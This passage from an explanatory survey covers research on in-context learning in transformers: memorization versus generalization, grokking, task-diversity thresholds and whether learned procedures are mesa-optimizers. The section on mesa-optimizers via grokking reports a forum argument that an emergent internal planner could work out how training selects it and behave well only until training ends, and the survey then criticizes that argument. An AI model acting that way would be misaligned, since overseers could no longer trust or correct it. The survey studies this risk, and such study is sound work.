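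Wurgaft and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using relative distance, which is 0 when a network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. In networks that still generalized after 100,000 steps, relative distance kept rising. But it can rise while a network becomes *more* like the generalizing predictor. For example, if the two predictors are 10 units apart and a network is 4 units from the generalizing one and 9 from the memorizing one, its relative distance is 0.25. If these distances fall to 3 and 7, the relative distance rises to 0.30. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks, so their result shows a drift but does not show that the networks lost generalization.

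The researchers did find such a loss in urn experiments when they extended training to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512, and gradually lowered the learning rate. But it came later than their log-odds formula predicted. At a constant learning rate, some networks appeared to stop partway towards the memorizing predictor, though the theory requires them to reach it. In line fitting, the effect of lowering the learning rate disappeared when the researchers changed only the length of the warm-up.

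An upper threshold like the one Gibson and colleagues infer could reconcile much of this evidence. Only networks trained on fewer tasks than the threshold would drift back to memorizing, sometimes extremely slowly. The threshold in Raventós and colleagues' experiments resembles K₂* more than K₁*, because networks just below it generalized for a time. If storage capacity set that threshold, widening a network should raise it, but this happened only with their small network and not with their main one. Storage is therefore a well-supported explanation for the Markov chain results but a doubtful one for the main regression result. No finite experiment can show that generalization is permanent, but it can last through all the training that researchers have tried.

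### Grokking reverses the order

In grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in January 2022, a network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones. After much more training with little visible change, it begins to generalize. Either the memorizing or the general solution can form first, and long training can favour either one, which gives four possible outcomes.

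| Solution that forms first | Solution that long training favours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General | General | Lasting generalization |
| General | Memorizing | Transient generalization |
| Memorizing | General | Grokking |
| Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorization throughout |

Which solution training reaches first depends partly on how hard the general circuit is to build. Grokking experiments often use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. One network trained on this task learned a general solution that used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. That solution needs several coordinated parts, while a network can memorize answers one at a time. An induction head also has two interdependent parts, but small early gains help it form quickly. Training on a large number of Markov chains also delays memorization.

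Which solution long training favours depends on the data. In the experiments with Markov chains, every sequence is new but comes from a stored chain, so memorizing the chains improves predictions. A typical grokking experiment repeats a fixed set of examples. Both solutions can answer all of these correctly, so memorizing has no advantage in accuracy on them, and a preference for efficient solutions can decide which one training keeps.

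*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines efficiency as how confidently a circuit can answer for a given size of weights. It proposes that grokking occurs when the general solution is slower to learn but more efficient. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing does not, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. In line with this theory, the paper demonstrates "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalized perfectly fell back to low accuracy on new examples. It also reports networks that generalized late and only partially.

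Weight decay favours whichever solution achieves the same result with smaller weights, and that need not be the general one. In grokking it favours the general circuit, but in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment it gradually removed the copying circuit once memorizing had made that circuit unnecessary.

Grokking can also occur when a network learns tasks from its context. In *Learning to grok* (2024), each task is a rule z = ax + by, calculated modulo a prime, with a and b hidden. If the prime is 7, a is 2 and b is 3, then x = 1 and y = 4 give 14, which is 0 modulo 7. The network must work out the rule from examples of x, y and z. It first learned to solve the training tasks and later, if there were enough of them, learned to solve new ones by combining what it had learned. A network can therefore learn to solve new tasks in context before or after it memorizes the training tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective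 on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of problem but selects training tasks that differ in one hidden value at a time, so that the network can build on what it has already learned. The delay may therefore depend on how the tasks are related as well as on their number.

### Could a mesa-optimizer arise by grokking?

The forum post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* argues that an internal optimizer could emerge in the same way as a grokked circuit. In its scenario, a network has memorized very complex behaviour in a richly structured environment. A circuit that plans actions might match this behaviour in only a few situations at first. Using the planner in those situations would still simplify the network if the planner and a rule for when to use it took fewer bits than the memorized behaviour they replaced. For example, replacing 5,000 bits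 of memorized behaviour with a 2,000-bit planner and a 500-bit rule would save 2,500 bits. A planner that worked in more situations would save more, so training could gradually give it control.

According to the post, training would select this planner only for matching the memorized behaviour, so it would not determine the planner's goals in other situations. If the planner were much more capable than the rest of the network, it might also work out how training was selecting it and behave well only until training ended. The post describes the danger as greatest if the planner forms before the network has memorized its training data, because its goals would then be even less constrained.

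The argument improves on the 2019 compression argument by describing a gradual takeover, in which a planner can be useful before it handles every situation. But it doesn't explain how the first working planner would form. One commenter objected that grokking experiments differ too much from language model training to provide the mechanism the post's argument depends on. The commenter concluded only that simple general solutions often exist but require many parts of a network to line up, and that regularization favours them once there is enough data.

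Other evidence weakens the argument. In 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a fully formed memorized solution prevented the general one from appearing, so a general circuit does not always replace stored answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that models follow identical reasoning paths before and after grokking. It concludes that grokking merely brings memorized facts into existing circuits, and reports limited transfer to new facts. Those findings come from models that reuse the same weights in several layers and may not apply to ordinary transformers.

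The largest gap in this evidence is that a general circuit need not be an optimizer. The Fourier solution calculates an answer, and the induction head looks up what followed earlier matches. Neither compares possible actions by how well they serve a goal, so neither is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. These experiments make it plausible that a compact procedure could emerge suddenly, even before memorization, but in none of them was that procedure a planner with its own objective.

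## What in the data and the model moves the threshold

A small network can learn a general procedure. Gibson and colleagues obtained the general predictor for Markov chains from a stripped-down transformer with eight adjustable parameters besides those that encode position. The smaller regression network of Raventós and colleagues has about 200,000 weights in its layers. The size a model needs depends on the procedure, especially on how much information it must keep from its examples. If the model is large enough, the training data affect whether it learns that procedure or relies on stored answers.

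### Thousands of tasks from one set of pictures

Kirsch and colleagues studied a harder problem than line fitting, in which a network classifies pictures after seeing up to 99 labelled examples. Thousands of distinct classification tasks are difficult to collect, so they generated them from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they treated every picture as a list of numbers, multiplied it by the same random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. The multiplication destroys the visible shape of a digit but keeps similar pictures roughly similar, so a network can still learn a task by comparing new pictures with labelled ones.

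A plain feed-forward network that received one picture at a time, with no other examples from the same task, could fit a number of tasks proportional to its size, but it failed on new tasks. A transformer that read a sequence of labelled pictures could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, once it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

The researchers also compared the transformer's accuracy at the start and end of a sequence of examples. With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them, so its accuracy did not improve as it read more examples. With more tasks, its accuracy did improve, but only on tasks from training. With the most tasks, it also improved on new ones, even when the pictures showed clothing instead of digits.

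The change to general learning was abrupt for digits and smoother for clothing. Near 6,000 tasks with digits, small transformers that differed only in random seed either memorized or generalized, with almost none in between. The threshold also varied with the set-up. In another experiment, the networks still memorized with 16,384 tasks and generalized with 65,536. Strong weight decay did not make the memorizing networks grok.

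After training on scrambled digits, the transformer could learn to classify other kinds of pictures. The table shows its accuracy after 99 examples; guessing would give 10%. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. The last column is for a classifier trained with gradient descent on only those 99 examples.

| Pictures | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
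| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The transformer did better than gradient descent on every dataset, but it was only slightly better than guessing on house numbers. Its accuracy on colour photographs rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues trained and tested it on features from a network already trained on photographs, instead of on the raw pictures. The learned procedure therefore seems to work well only when pictures of the same class have similar input values.

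### Memory for what the examples reveal

Ordinary training stores what a network learns in its weights. A network that learns in context must instead store it in working memory, the internal numbers it carries from earlier parts of the input to later ones. This memory has a fixed size in a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, but grows with the input in a transformer, which keeps a record of every earlier item.

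Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory of several architectures and found that those with equally large memories learned about equally well from examples, even though their numbers of weights differed markedly. They concluded that memory limits this kind of learning more than the number of weights does. The LSTM in the table carries 512 numbers from one example to the next, while a transformer with the paper's default settings has stored about 200,000 after 100 examples. The LSTM's small memory may not fully explain its poor results, because larger LSTMs were also harder to train.

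The memory a procedure needs depends on how compactly it can summarize the examples. Ridge regression with eight coefficients needs only the running totals in XᵀX and Xᵀy, which contain 44 distinct numbers however many examples there are. For a Markov chain with ten states, 100 transition counts are enough. But a procedure that compares each new picture with all the earlier ones has to store them all.

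Language models have the same difficulty with long texts. *Key-Value Means* (2026) points out that a fixed-size memory has to represent more information as a text gets longer, which is a problem when the information is hard to compress. It proposes a transformer whose compressed memory can grow more slowly than the text. For example, if the memory grows with the square root of the text's length, a text 100 times as long needs ten times as much memory.

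Less memory can help a model generalize. In *When Less Memory Helps*, Park and Yang (2026) gave networks some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, in random order, and trained them only to recall those pixels. They then tested the networks on pixels they had not seen. The score is the average of the accuracy on ink and on background, so chance is 0.5. A transformer recalled the given pixels perfectly but scored 0.50 on the missing ones, because it predicted only background. RWKV-7, a recurrent network, scored 0.97 on the given pixels and 0.86 on the missing ones. When the context was replaced with a different digit that had the same amount of ink, RWKV-7's score on the missing pixels fell to 0.64, so it was using the particular digit it had been given.

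The transformer had enough memory to copy every pixel, and copying was all it needed to do. RWKV-7 had to compress the digit, which is easier for a network that has learned what digits look like. Limited memory here discourages copying from the context, which is different from memorizing a list of tasks instead of learning a general procedure. The comparison also rests on one training run per architecture. The two results on memory are still compatible, because a network needs enough memory to hold what it has learned from the examples, but may learn nothing more general if it can hold the examples themselves. Park and Yang found the greatest benefit with a moderate amount of memory.

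### Capacity has two opposite effects

Kirsch and colleagues found that general learning appeared only in sufficiently large transformers. But Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small network raised the number of tasks it needed to learn the general procedure, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more. These findings are compatible because a network needs a certain capacity to run the general procedure, while additional capacity lets it store more tasks.

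The invented sizes from the comparison of description lengths illustrate this. The general procedure takes 20,000 bits, and a list takes 8,000 bits plus 64 for each task. If training involves 1,000 tasks, the list takes 72,000 bits.

| Capacity (bits) | Most tasks the network can store | What fits with 1,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 109 | Neither solution |
| 25,000 | 265 | Only the general procedure |
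| 1,000,000 | 15,500 | Both solutions |

Increasing capacity from 15,000 to 25,000 bits makes general learning possible, as in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues. Increasing it to 1,000,000 bits makes memorizing possible too. A complete list of the tasks would then fit until there were more than 15,500 of them, so more capacity can raise the threshold. When both solutions fit, the outcome depends on factors such as which one training finds first and how much accuracy the list adds.

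Gibson and colleagues found both effects in their smaller network without an induction head. A longer task vector let the network store more chains and eventually made general prediction possible. But the network made general predictions only when it was trained on many chains. When trained on few, it still identified stored chains, even though it had enough room for the general solution.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a similar pattern in single-digit arithmetic. They trained transformers on sums and differences but left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model that could learn the arithmetic, with 1,460 parameters, solved all four. Models with between 5,260 and 10.6 million parameters solved none, although they solved every problem they had seen.

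This is weak evidence about general procedures. It depends on only four problems, and Barron and White reported each model's best score during training on an evaluation that included them. When they tested the smallest model on additions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got none right. They call its success narrow extrapolation. When they trained the models on arithmetic and a list of capital cities together, no model solved the missing problems. A small model may therefore be forced to use regularities in its data without learning a rule that applies more broadly.

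### Building the generality into the network

Developers can reduce the need for varied tasks by building some of the generality into the architecture. Kirsch and colleagues compared their transformer with VSML, an earlier system made of many small LSTMs that share weights. Because of this sharing, reordering VSML's inputs or outputs makes no difference. Changing the number of training tasks had only a small effect on VSML. It also scored higher than the transformer on every set of real pictures, with 79.0% on digits and 24.1% on colour photographs.

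Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), describes an experiment with SymLA, a similar system for agents. In a small grid world, collecting a heart earned a reward of +1 and stepping on a trap earned −1. The positions changed between episodes, but the rewards stayed the same throughout training. An ordinary recurrent agent learned to go straight for hearts. When Kirsch swapped the two rewards, it kept collecting hearts and lost points. SymLA began with a reward near zero in both versions and learned from experience which object to collect.

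SymLA had to learn the value of each object from scratch because its architecture could not tie a fixed meaning to either one. The network's design provided the variety that the transformer got from thousands of shuffled tasks. This design has limits, however. SymLA also learned to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts, but after training with two machines it did badly with eight or more.

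### Too much variety can stall training

Adding tasks doesn't always help, because a network can fail to learn either the memorizing or the general solution in the time available. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss often barely changed for long periods. In one run it fell sharply only after about 35,000 steps. Before that, the network memorized small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose.

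More tasks made these plateaus longer, and larger batches made them shorter. After 50,000 steps, networks trained on too few tasks had memorized, while some trained on very many tasks were still on the plateau. With a fixed training budget, task diversity can therefore be too high as well as too low. Kirsch and colleagues note that the stalled networks might have generalized or memorized with more training.

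The plateau disappeared when a fraction of each batch used the same order of labels and the rest had shuffled labels. The network first memorized the repeated order, then learned the general procedure. A mixture of easy regularities and varied tasks can thus be better than varied tasks alone. Gibson and colleagues found something similar in Markov chains, where small statistical biases helped the induction head form.

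The threshold also depends on how difficult each task is. In both Bai and Huang's model of linear attention and the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, tasks with more input dimensions required more variety. Adding tasks helped most when the context was long.

### Clusters, rare items and changing meanings

Early explanations of in-context learning focused more on how items are distributed than on the number of tasks. Language models had learned to use examples in their input without being trained specifically to do so. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) proposed that features of natural text were partly responsible. For example, a rare name may be absent from most documents but occur many times in one.

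The researchers tested this idea with Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. They gave a transformer eight pictures with their labels and trained it to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store all the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could copy its label instead. They tested copying with new characters given random labels, and storage with familiar characters that did not appear among the examples.

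Several changes to the data made the networks rely more on the context:

- A larger share of the training sequences was bursty.
- The number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 when the researchers added rotated and mirrored versions. Each character then occurred less often.
- Each character had several possible labels, with one of them used consistently within a sequence.
- Pictures of the same character varied more, which made storing labels harder and hampered copying less.

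Bursty sequences and many characters were both necessary. In most of these experiments, better copying came with worse recall of stored labels, and some networks lost the ability to copy as training went on.

Skewed training data let a single network both memorize labels and learn new ones from context. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. When Chan and colleagues gave their 12,800 characters this distribution, the networks memorized the labels of the ten most common, which account for about 29% of all draws, but never those of the rare characters. They still learned new characters from context. A single model can therefore be on different sides of the threshold for common and rare items, which a count of distinct tasks doesn't capture.

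The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks with as many parameters as the transformer never did better than chance at learning new characters from context. Chan and colleagues did not settle why, but the later results on working memory suggest a reason.

### Stable environments and reliable cues

The usefulness of stored answers and examples in the context depends on whether the answers stay correct and the examples are accurate. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied these properties separately, as environmental stability and cue reliability, and trained 819 networks for 50,000 steps each.

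In one experiment, the networks had to label Omniglot characters as 0 or 1 after seeing two labelled characters, one of which matched the character in question. The correct labels changed at random during training, and the labels in the context were sometimes wrong. The researchers then gave the networks contexts that contradicted the current labels and measured preference for the context as

S = E_stored / (E_context + E_stored)

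where E_stored is the error relative to the stored answer and E_context is the error relative to the answer in the context. If these are 0.4 and 0.1, S is 0.8, so the network relies mostly on the context.

As expected, the networks used the context when labels changed often and the cues were reliable, and they relied more on stored labels as the environment became more stable. Cue reliability mattered most over a wide range of instability, up to a correlation of about 0.95 between a character's labels at successive training steps. At 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average, and the network classifies the character only about three times in that period. At 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps and the network classifies the character about 158 times, so storing the label is much more useful.

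In the other experiment, the networks saw ten noisy points from a sine wave and had to predict another. The wave's height and horizontal position changed from one training step to the next. Higher stability again led the networks to rely on their weights. But the formula that Ku and colleagues used to make the waves more stable also makes them more alike. At a stability of 0.8, the long-run variance of the wave's height and position is a ninth of its value at zero stability, so one stored wave fits most cases fairly well. The sine results therefore don't separate the effect of stability from that of task diversity. The character experiment does not have this problem, because each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every level of stability.

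The two experiments also differed in which solution the networks learned first. In a fully stable environment, the networks in the character experiment relied on the context at first and gradually moved to stored labels. In the sine experiment, at a stability of 0.8, the networks started with a stored wave and learned to use the points later. Ku and colleagues explained this by how hard each solution was to learn, which they measured as the total loss over training in an environment that strongly favoured it. In both experiments, the easier solution appeared first. Copying a label was easier to learn than storing 1,623 of them, and storing one wave was easier than learning to fit a new one.

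To test the explanation, they reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. They estimate that the networks then encounter every character often enough to store its label about 26 times sooner. The networks first relied on stored labels and later switched to the context. This is good evidence that the time needed to learn each solution determines which comes first. The later switch is harder to interpret because the learning rate fell during training while the labels kept changing, which may have left the stored labels out of date.

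### How far the analogy with evolution goes

Ku and colleagues derived their predictions from biology. They compare stored solutions to genetic evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals released by predators. Biologists expect plasticity when conditions vary and reliable cues are available, and fixed traits when conditions are stable. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019, using plants and animals.

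The main effects of stability and reliability match the biological analogy, but they also follow from the simpler principle that a good predictor relies on whichever source of information is more accurate. The biological theory also implies that plasticity should disappear in stable environments because maintaining it is a burden. In the character experiment with perfect cues, however, the networks kept relying on the context even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping the ability to adapt may be almost no burden for a transformer, or that storing the labels may be too hard to learn. Nguyen and Reddy's results on weight decay suggest that the burden depends on how developers train the network.

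Ku and colleagues limit the analogy to the problem that both systems solve, and don't extend it to their mechanisms. They leave open whether transformers show a version of the Baldwin effect, in which plasticity helps a population survive long enough for evolution to fix a useful trait genetically. The equivalent in a network would be early in-context learning that makes the solution easier to store later. In their 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, where using stored labels helped networks learn to copy.

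## Whether the learned procedure is an optimizer

A network trained on enough line-fitting tasks makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression, even for rules that were not in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether such a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues would call it one only if it runs a search internally. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, also counts systems that steer effectively without searching. Under a third criterion, anything that keeps learning after training has fixed its weights is an optimizer.

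### Three criteria for one learner

Ridge regression is the solution to an optimization problem. For a line through the origin, it gives the slope w that minimizes

J(w) = (y₁ − wx₁)² + (y₂ − wx₂)² + … + σ²w²

Suppose again that the context pairs the input 1 with the output 1.5 and the input 2 with the output 2.7, and that σ² is 0.25. A network could find the best slope in at least three ways:

- It could try the slopes 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, calculate J for each and keep the slope with the lowest value. J is 0.54 at 1.2, 0.47 at 1.3 and 0.51 at 1.4, so it would choose 1.3.
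- It could start with a slope of 0 and repeatedly move it in the direction that lowers J, which is gradient descent.
- It could use the ridge formula, which divides 6.9 by 5.25 and gives 1.31.

With a fine enough grid and enough steps, all three methods give the same predictions. Trying many slopes meets the strict definition, but using the formula does not, because it computes only one slope. Gradient descent is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary gradient descent as a search, but a network with a few layers can run only a few steps of it.

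Under the strict definition, a network could become less like an optimizer when it crosses the task diversity threshold and stops relying on its stored tasks. The memorizing predictor scores every stored rule by its squared error, which is closer to a search with an explicit objective than the ridge formula is, although the predictor averages the rules instead of choosing one.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that the strict definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only its final choice matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and each movement affects where it can go next. The missile may steer by fixed formulas and a simple model of its target, so it can be very effective without searching. A chess program is both a controller and a selection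 process, because it gets one chance at each move in a real game but chooses the move by comparing many continuations.

Demski doesn't settle on a precise boundary between selection and control. Demski considers whether only the end result matters or every choice along the way does, but rejects this test because natural selection is clearly a selection process even though it runs continuously. Control is also harder to measure than selection. We can compare the option a selection process picks with a random one from the same set, but a controller follows only one path, so we have to imagine what else it could have done.

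Ridge regression fits the category of control only loosely. Like a controller, the network makes predictions in sequence and can't revise them. But its predictions don't affect the data that follow, whereas a missile's steering changes what its sensors detect. If the same formula estimated how strongly a heater warms a room, and that estimate set the heater's power, the whole system would be a controller.

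Learning at run time is the loosest criterion, and both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor meet it. In 2020 Demski described a spectrum of such learning, from locating a task the model already knows to learning a new one, and illustrated it with weather forecasts.

Suppose rain always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster that knows this needs to see only one rainy day to predict the next. If rain instead becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the forecasts change with every rainy day in the input, but the forecaster still applies one fixed pattern. If the pattern itself keeps changing, so that rain sometimes alternates with sunshine and sometimes follows a longer cycle, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern. Its model of the weather then starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski suggests that at some level of variety, a general way of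 adapting may be easier to learn than all the separate patterns.

Demski would reserve the term "mesa-learner" for the general end of this spectrum. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does sums after seeing a few examples, it probably uses the examples to recognize the task as arithmetic, which it already knows. A parody of Harry Potter is harder to place because the model may never have seen that exact task, but it relies on much stored knowledge and could not learn to do the same in an alien language.

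The line-fitting problem shows why the boundary is unclear. The memorizing predictor locates a task among M stored slopes. As M grows, its weighted average of those slopes approaches the ridge estimate, so learning a new slope is equivalent to locating it on an infinitely long list. No network can store that list, so a network would have to compute the ridge estimate another way.

### The dispute over meta-reinforcement learning

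These criteria led to conflicting conclusions in a 2020 dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. The agents had learned to solve bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks on many bandit problems, with new payouts in every episode. After training, with the weights fixed, the networks first tried the different machines and then concentrated on the best one. Yan Duan and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar method on bandits and mazes. Their network received its past actions and rewards as inputs and kept its internal state from one episode to the next, so it could use what it found out in one attempt in later ones. Both groups concluded that the network had become a learning algorithm separate from the one that trained it.

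Adam Scholl presented this work to alignment researchers in a forum post, and many readers treated it as evidence about mesa-optimization. Demski first called it significant evidence that mesa-optimizers were common, but later called it a small amount of evidence.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected that the result follows from basic theory. The agent doesn't know in advance which machine is best, so any good policy has to depend on the rewards the agent has received. Since reinforcement learning often finds good policies, Shah argued, nobody should be surprised or change their views when it produces an agent that adapts.

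A small example supports the objection. Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and their positions are set at random in each episode. An agent that ignores its rewards wins half the time. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss also wins half the time on its first turn, but 68% of the time on every later turn. The best possible policy only has to keep a running total. It adds one for each win on the left machine or loss on the right, subtracts one for each loss on the left or win on the right, and plays left if the total is positive and right otherwise. Its success rate rises towards 80% without comparing plans.

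Shah distinguished two meanings of mesa-optimization. The first is that a policy adapts while its weights stay fixed, and Shah couldn't imagine an intelligent agent trained by deep reinforcement learning that didn't do this. The second is that the weights encode a search algorithm. The bandit results are almost no evidence for this, because they show only behaviour.

Scholl replied that the researchers were experienced in machine learning, so their interest in the result probably didn't come from ignorance of basic theory. Scholl also found it hard to see how an agent could find the exits of mazes quickly and reliably without doing something that could reasonably be called search. One experiment had tested whether a trained network merely repeated actions that had been rewarded or planned ahead with an internal model, and the results favoured planning. Wang and colleagues also proposed that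 the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. Scholl argued that if the prefrontal cortex searches, larger networks of this kind might too.

The planning experiment is the strongest of these arguments, but it also relies on behaviour. Suppose a left button leads to room A and a right button to room B, except that one press in five leads to the other room. An agent presses left, ends up in room B and finds a reward. If it repeats rewarded actions, it will press left again. If it plans, it will press right, the more reliable route to room B. But a four-entry table gives the same answer: press right after a reward in B or no reward in A, and left after a reward in A or no reward in B. Training could store this table in the weights, and the agent would appear to plan without looking ahead.

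Hubinger agreed that the bandit results were not new evidence of mesa-optimization, because they did not show the networks' internal structure. The 2019 paper had nevertheless called these studies "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

The participants also discussed why training would produce a second learner. Demski suggested that the outer algorithm might receive too little reward, or change the weights too slowly, to help within a single task. Hubinger added that the outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it. If acting well during an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself. A critic pointed out that a training algorithm could update the weights after every step, so this explanation does not show that the network's learning must be more powerful than the outer algorithm.

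Demski saw no reason to count learning at run time as mesa-optimization in a game-playing agent but not in a text predictor. One possible difference is that GPT-3 has no recurrent memory, meaning it carries no separate memory from one token to the next. But GPT-3 can reconstruct what it has learned by processing the whole text again, so the lack of recurrence does not rule out learning.

### Gradient descent in one layer of attention

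Researchers could not settle the dispute by studying behaviour, so they began to look for optimization inside the network. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single layer of linear attention can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent.

Suppose that a linear model with coefficients w has to fit N examples. Half its average squared error is

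L(w) = [(w·x₁ − y₁)² + … + (w·x_N − y_N)²] / 2N

If the coefficients start at zero, the model predicts zero for every example, and the gradient of L is −(y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N)/N. Gradient descent moves the coefficients in the opposite direction, multiplied by a learning rate η:

w = (η/N)(y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N)

For a new input x_q, the model then predicts

w·x_q = (η/N)[y₁(x₁·x_q) + … + y_N(x_N·x_q)]

A layer of attention computes a query q from the current position, and a key k and a value v from each example. Linear attention multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results:

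v₁(k₁·q) + … + v_N(k_N·q)

The two expressions are identical if the query is x_q, each key is the example's input xᵢ, and each value is (η/N)yᵢ. The layer's weights can produce exactly these quantities when each position contains both an input and its output.

With the two examples from before, a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.3, gradient descent and attention both predict 3.105. Gradient descent adds up the products of the example inputs and outputs to get 6.9, multiplies by 0.3/2 to get a slope of 1.035, and multiplies the slope by the new input to get 3.105. Attention multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by the matching outputs to get 4.5 and 16.2, adds them to get 20.7, and multiplies by 0.3/2 to get 3.105.

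A second layer can take another step. The first layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from the example's output, leaving errors of 0.465 and 0.63. The second layer applies the same attention to these errors and adds 0.776 to the prediction, for a total of 3.881. Two ordinary steps of gradient descent give the same result. With more layers, the prediction approaches 4.14, the answer from ordinary least squares. The slope need not appear anywhere in the network, because each layer updates the outputs instead.

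The number of steps matters under the strict definition. A single step from zero is a fixed formula that sums the outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, without measuring how well a slope fits. From the second layer on, the calculation responds to the errors left by the current estimate. This is closer to a search guided by an objective, although the network still computes only one estimate at a time.

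### Evidence from trained networks

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on noise-free problems with ten inputs and ten examples, using new tasks at every step. The layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. They also matched on larger inputs than those used in training, although both the layer and gradient descent did badly there.

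The weights provide stronger evidence. Apart from differences of scale that don't affect the output, the trained weights matched the construction, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss as either one. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear self-attention can do no better than this construction. Because training had no better procedure to find, the match is less informative about larger networks.

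Networks with several layers outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. They more closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which transforms the inputs before each step. This helps when inputs vary much more in some directions than others, because a learning rate that suits one direction is then too large or too small for another. The researchers tuned ten additional numbers to match a five-layer network, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. Networks with ordinary softmax attention also performed well but matched the construction less closely.

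These networks were trained directly on regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers, produced by multiplying the previous list by a hidden matrix and adding noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so to predict well, the network had to estimate the matrix from the sequence instead of recalling a stored one.

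The researchers hypothesized that the network fits a linear model to the sequence by minimizing the model's squared error on the items so far. The evidence was strong for linear attention. One layer implemented one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a six-layer network, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 trained weights with almost no loss of accuracy, but the formula was too complicated to interpret directly as gradient descent.

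For full transformers, the evidence was less direct:

- The first layer combined each item with the previous one, creating the pairs of inputs and outputs that a regression needs. This is also the first step of an induction head.
- A simple linear readout from later layers predicted the next item more accurately with each layer, as it should if the network gradually improves an estimate.
- The prediction error of a seven-layer transformer fell with the length of the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer.
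- When the data had enough dimensions, linear attention could replace the softmax attention in any one layer after the first with little increase in error.

A readout shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Two systems can also make similar errors without working the same way. The evidence from full transformers therefore supports the hypothesis well, but it is weaker than the comparison of weights in a single layer.

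The networks could also solve regression problems in which inputs and outputs alternated, although they had never trained on them. But they made a systematic mistake because the first layer paired every item with the next, so it also paired each output with the next example's unrelated input. With n examples, this added n − 1 false pairs. The error rose before it fell, and the final predictions were worse than they could have been. Adding a learned separator between examples greatly reduced the problem.

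### Do language models do this?

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside controlled settings. A detailed critique on an alignment forum gave several reasons why the earlier paper does not explain how GPT models learn from examples, although some readers had taken it that way.

One reason is that examples play different roles in the two kinds of task. In a regression problem, they contain all the information the network needs about the rule. A language model that is given examples about France and England, then asked for the capital of Germany, has already learned the answer in training. The examples mainly show it what kind of continuation to give, which is closer to task location. It is also unclear how to turn a question about capital cities into a problem that gradient descent can solve.

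Another reason is that linear attention allows few possible procedures. One gradient step on a linear model is a simple calculation, so it is not very surprising that a linear layer can represent it. The critic was also unconvinced by GD++, because it added extra parameters to tune after plain gradient descent had failed to match the deeper networks. For softmax attention, the measured similarity was never high enough to show that the two models were the same.

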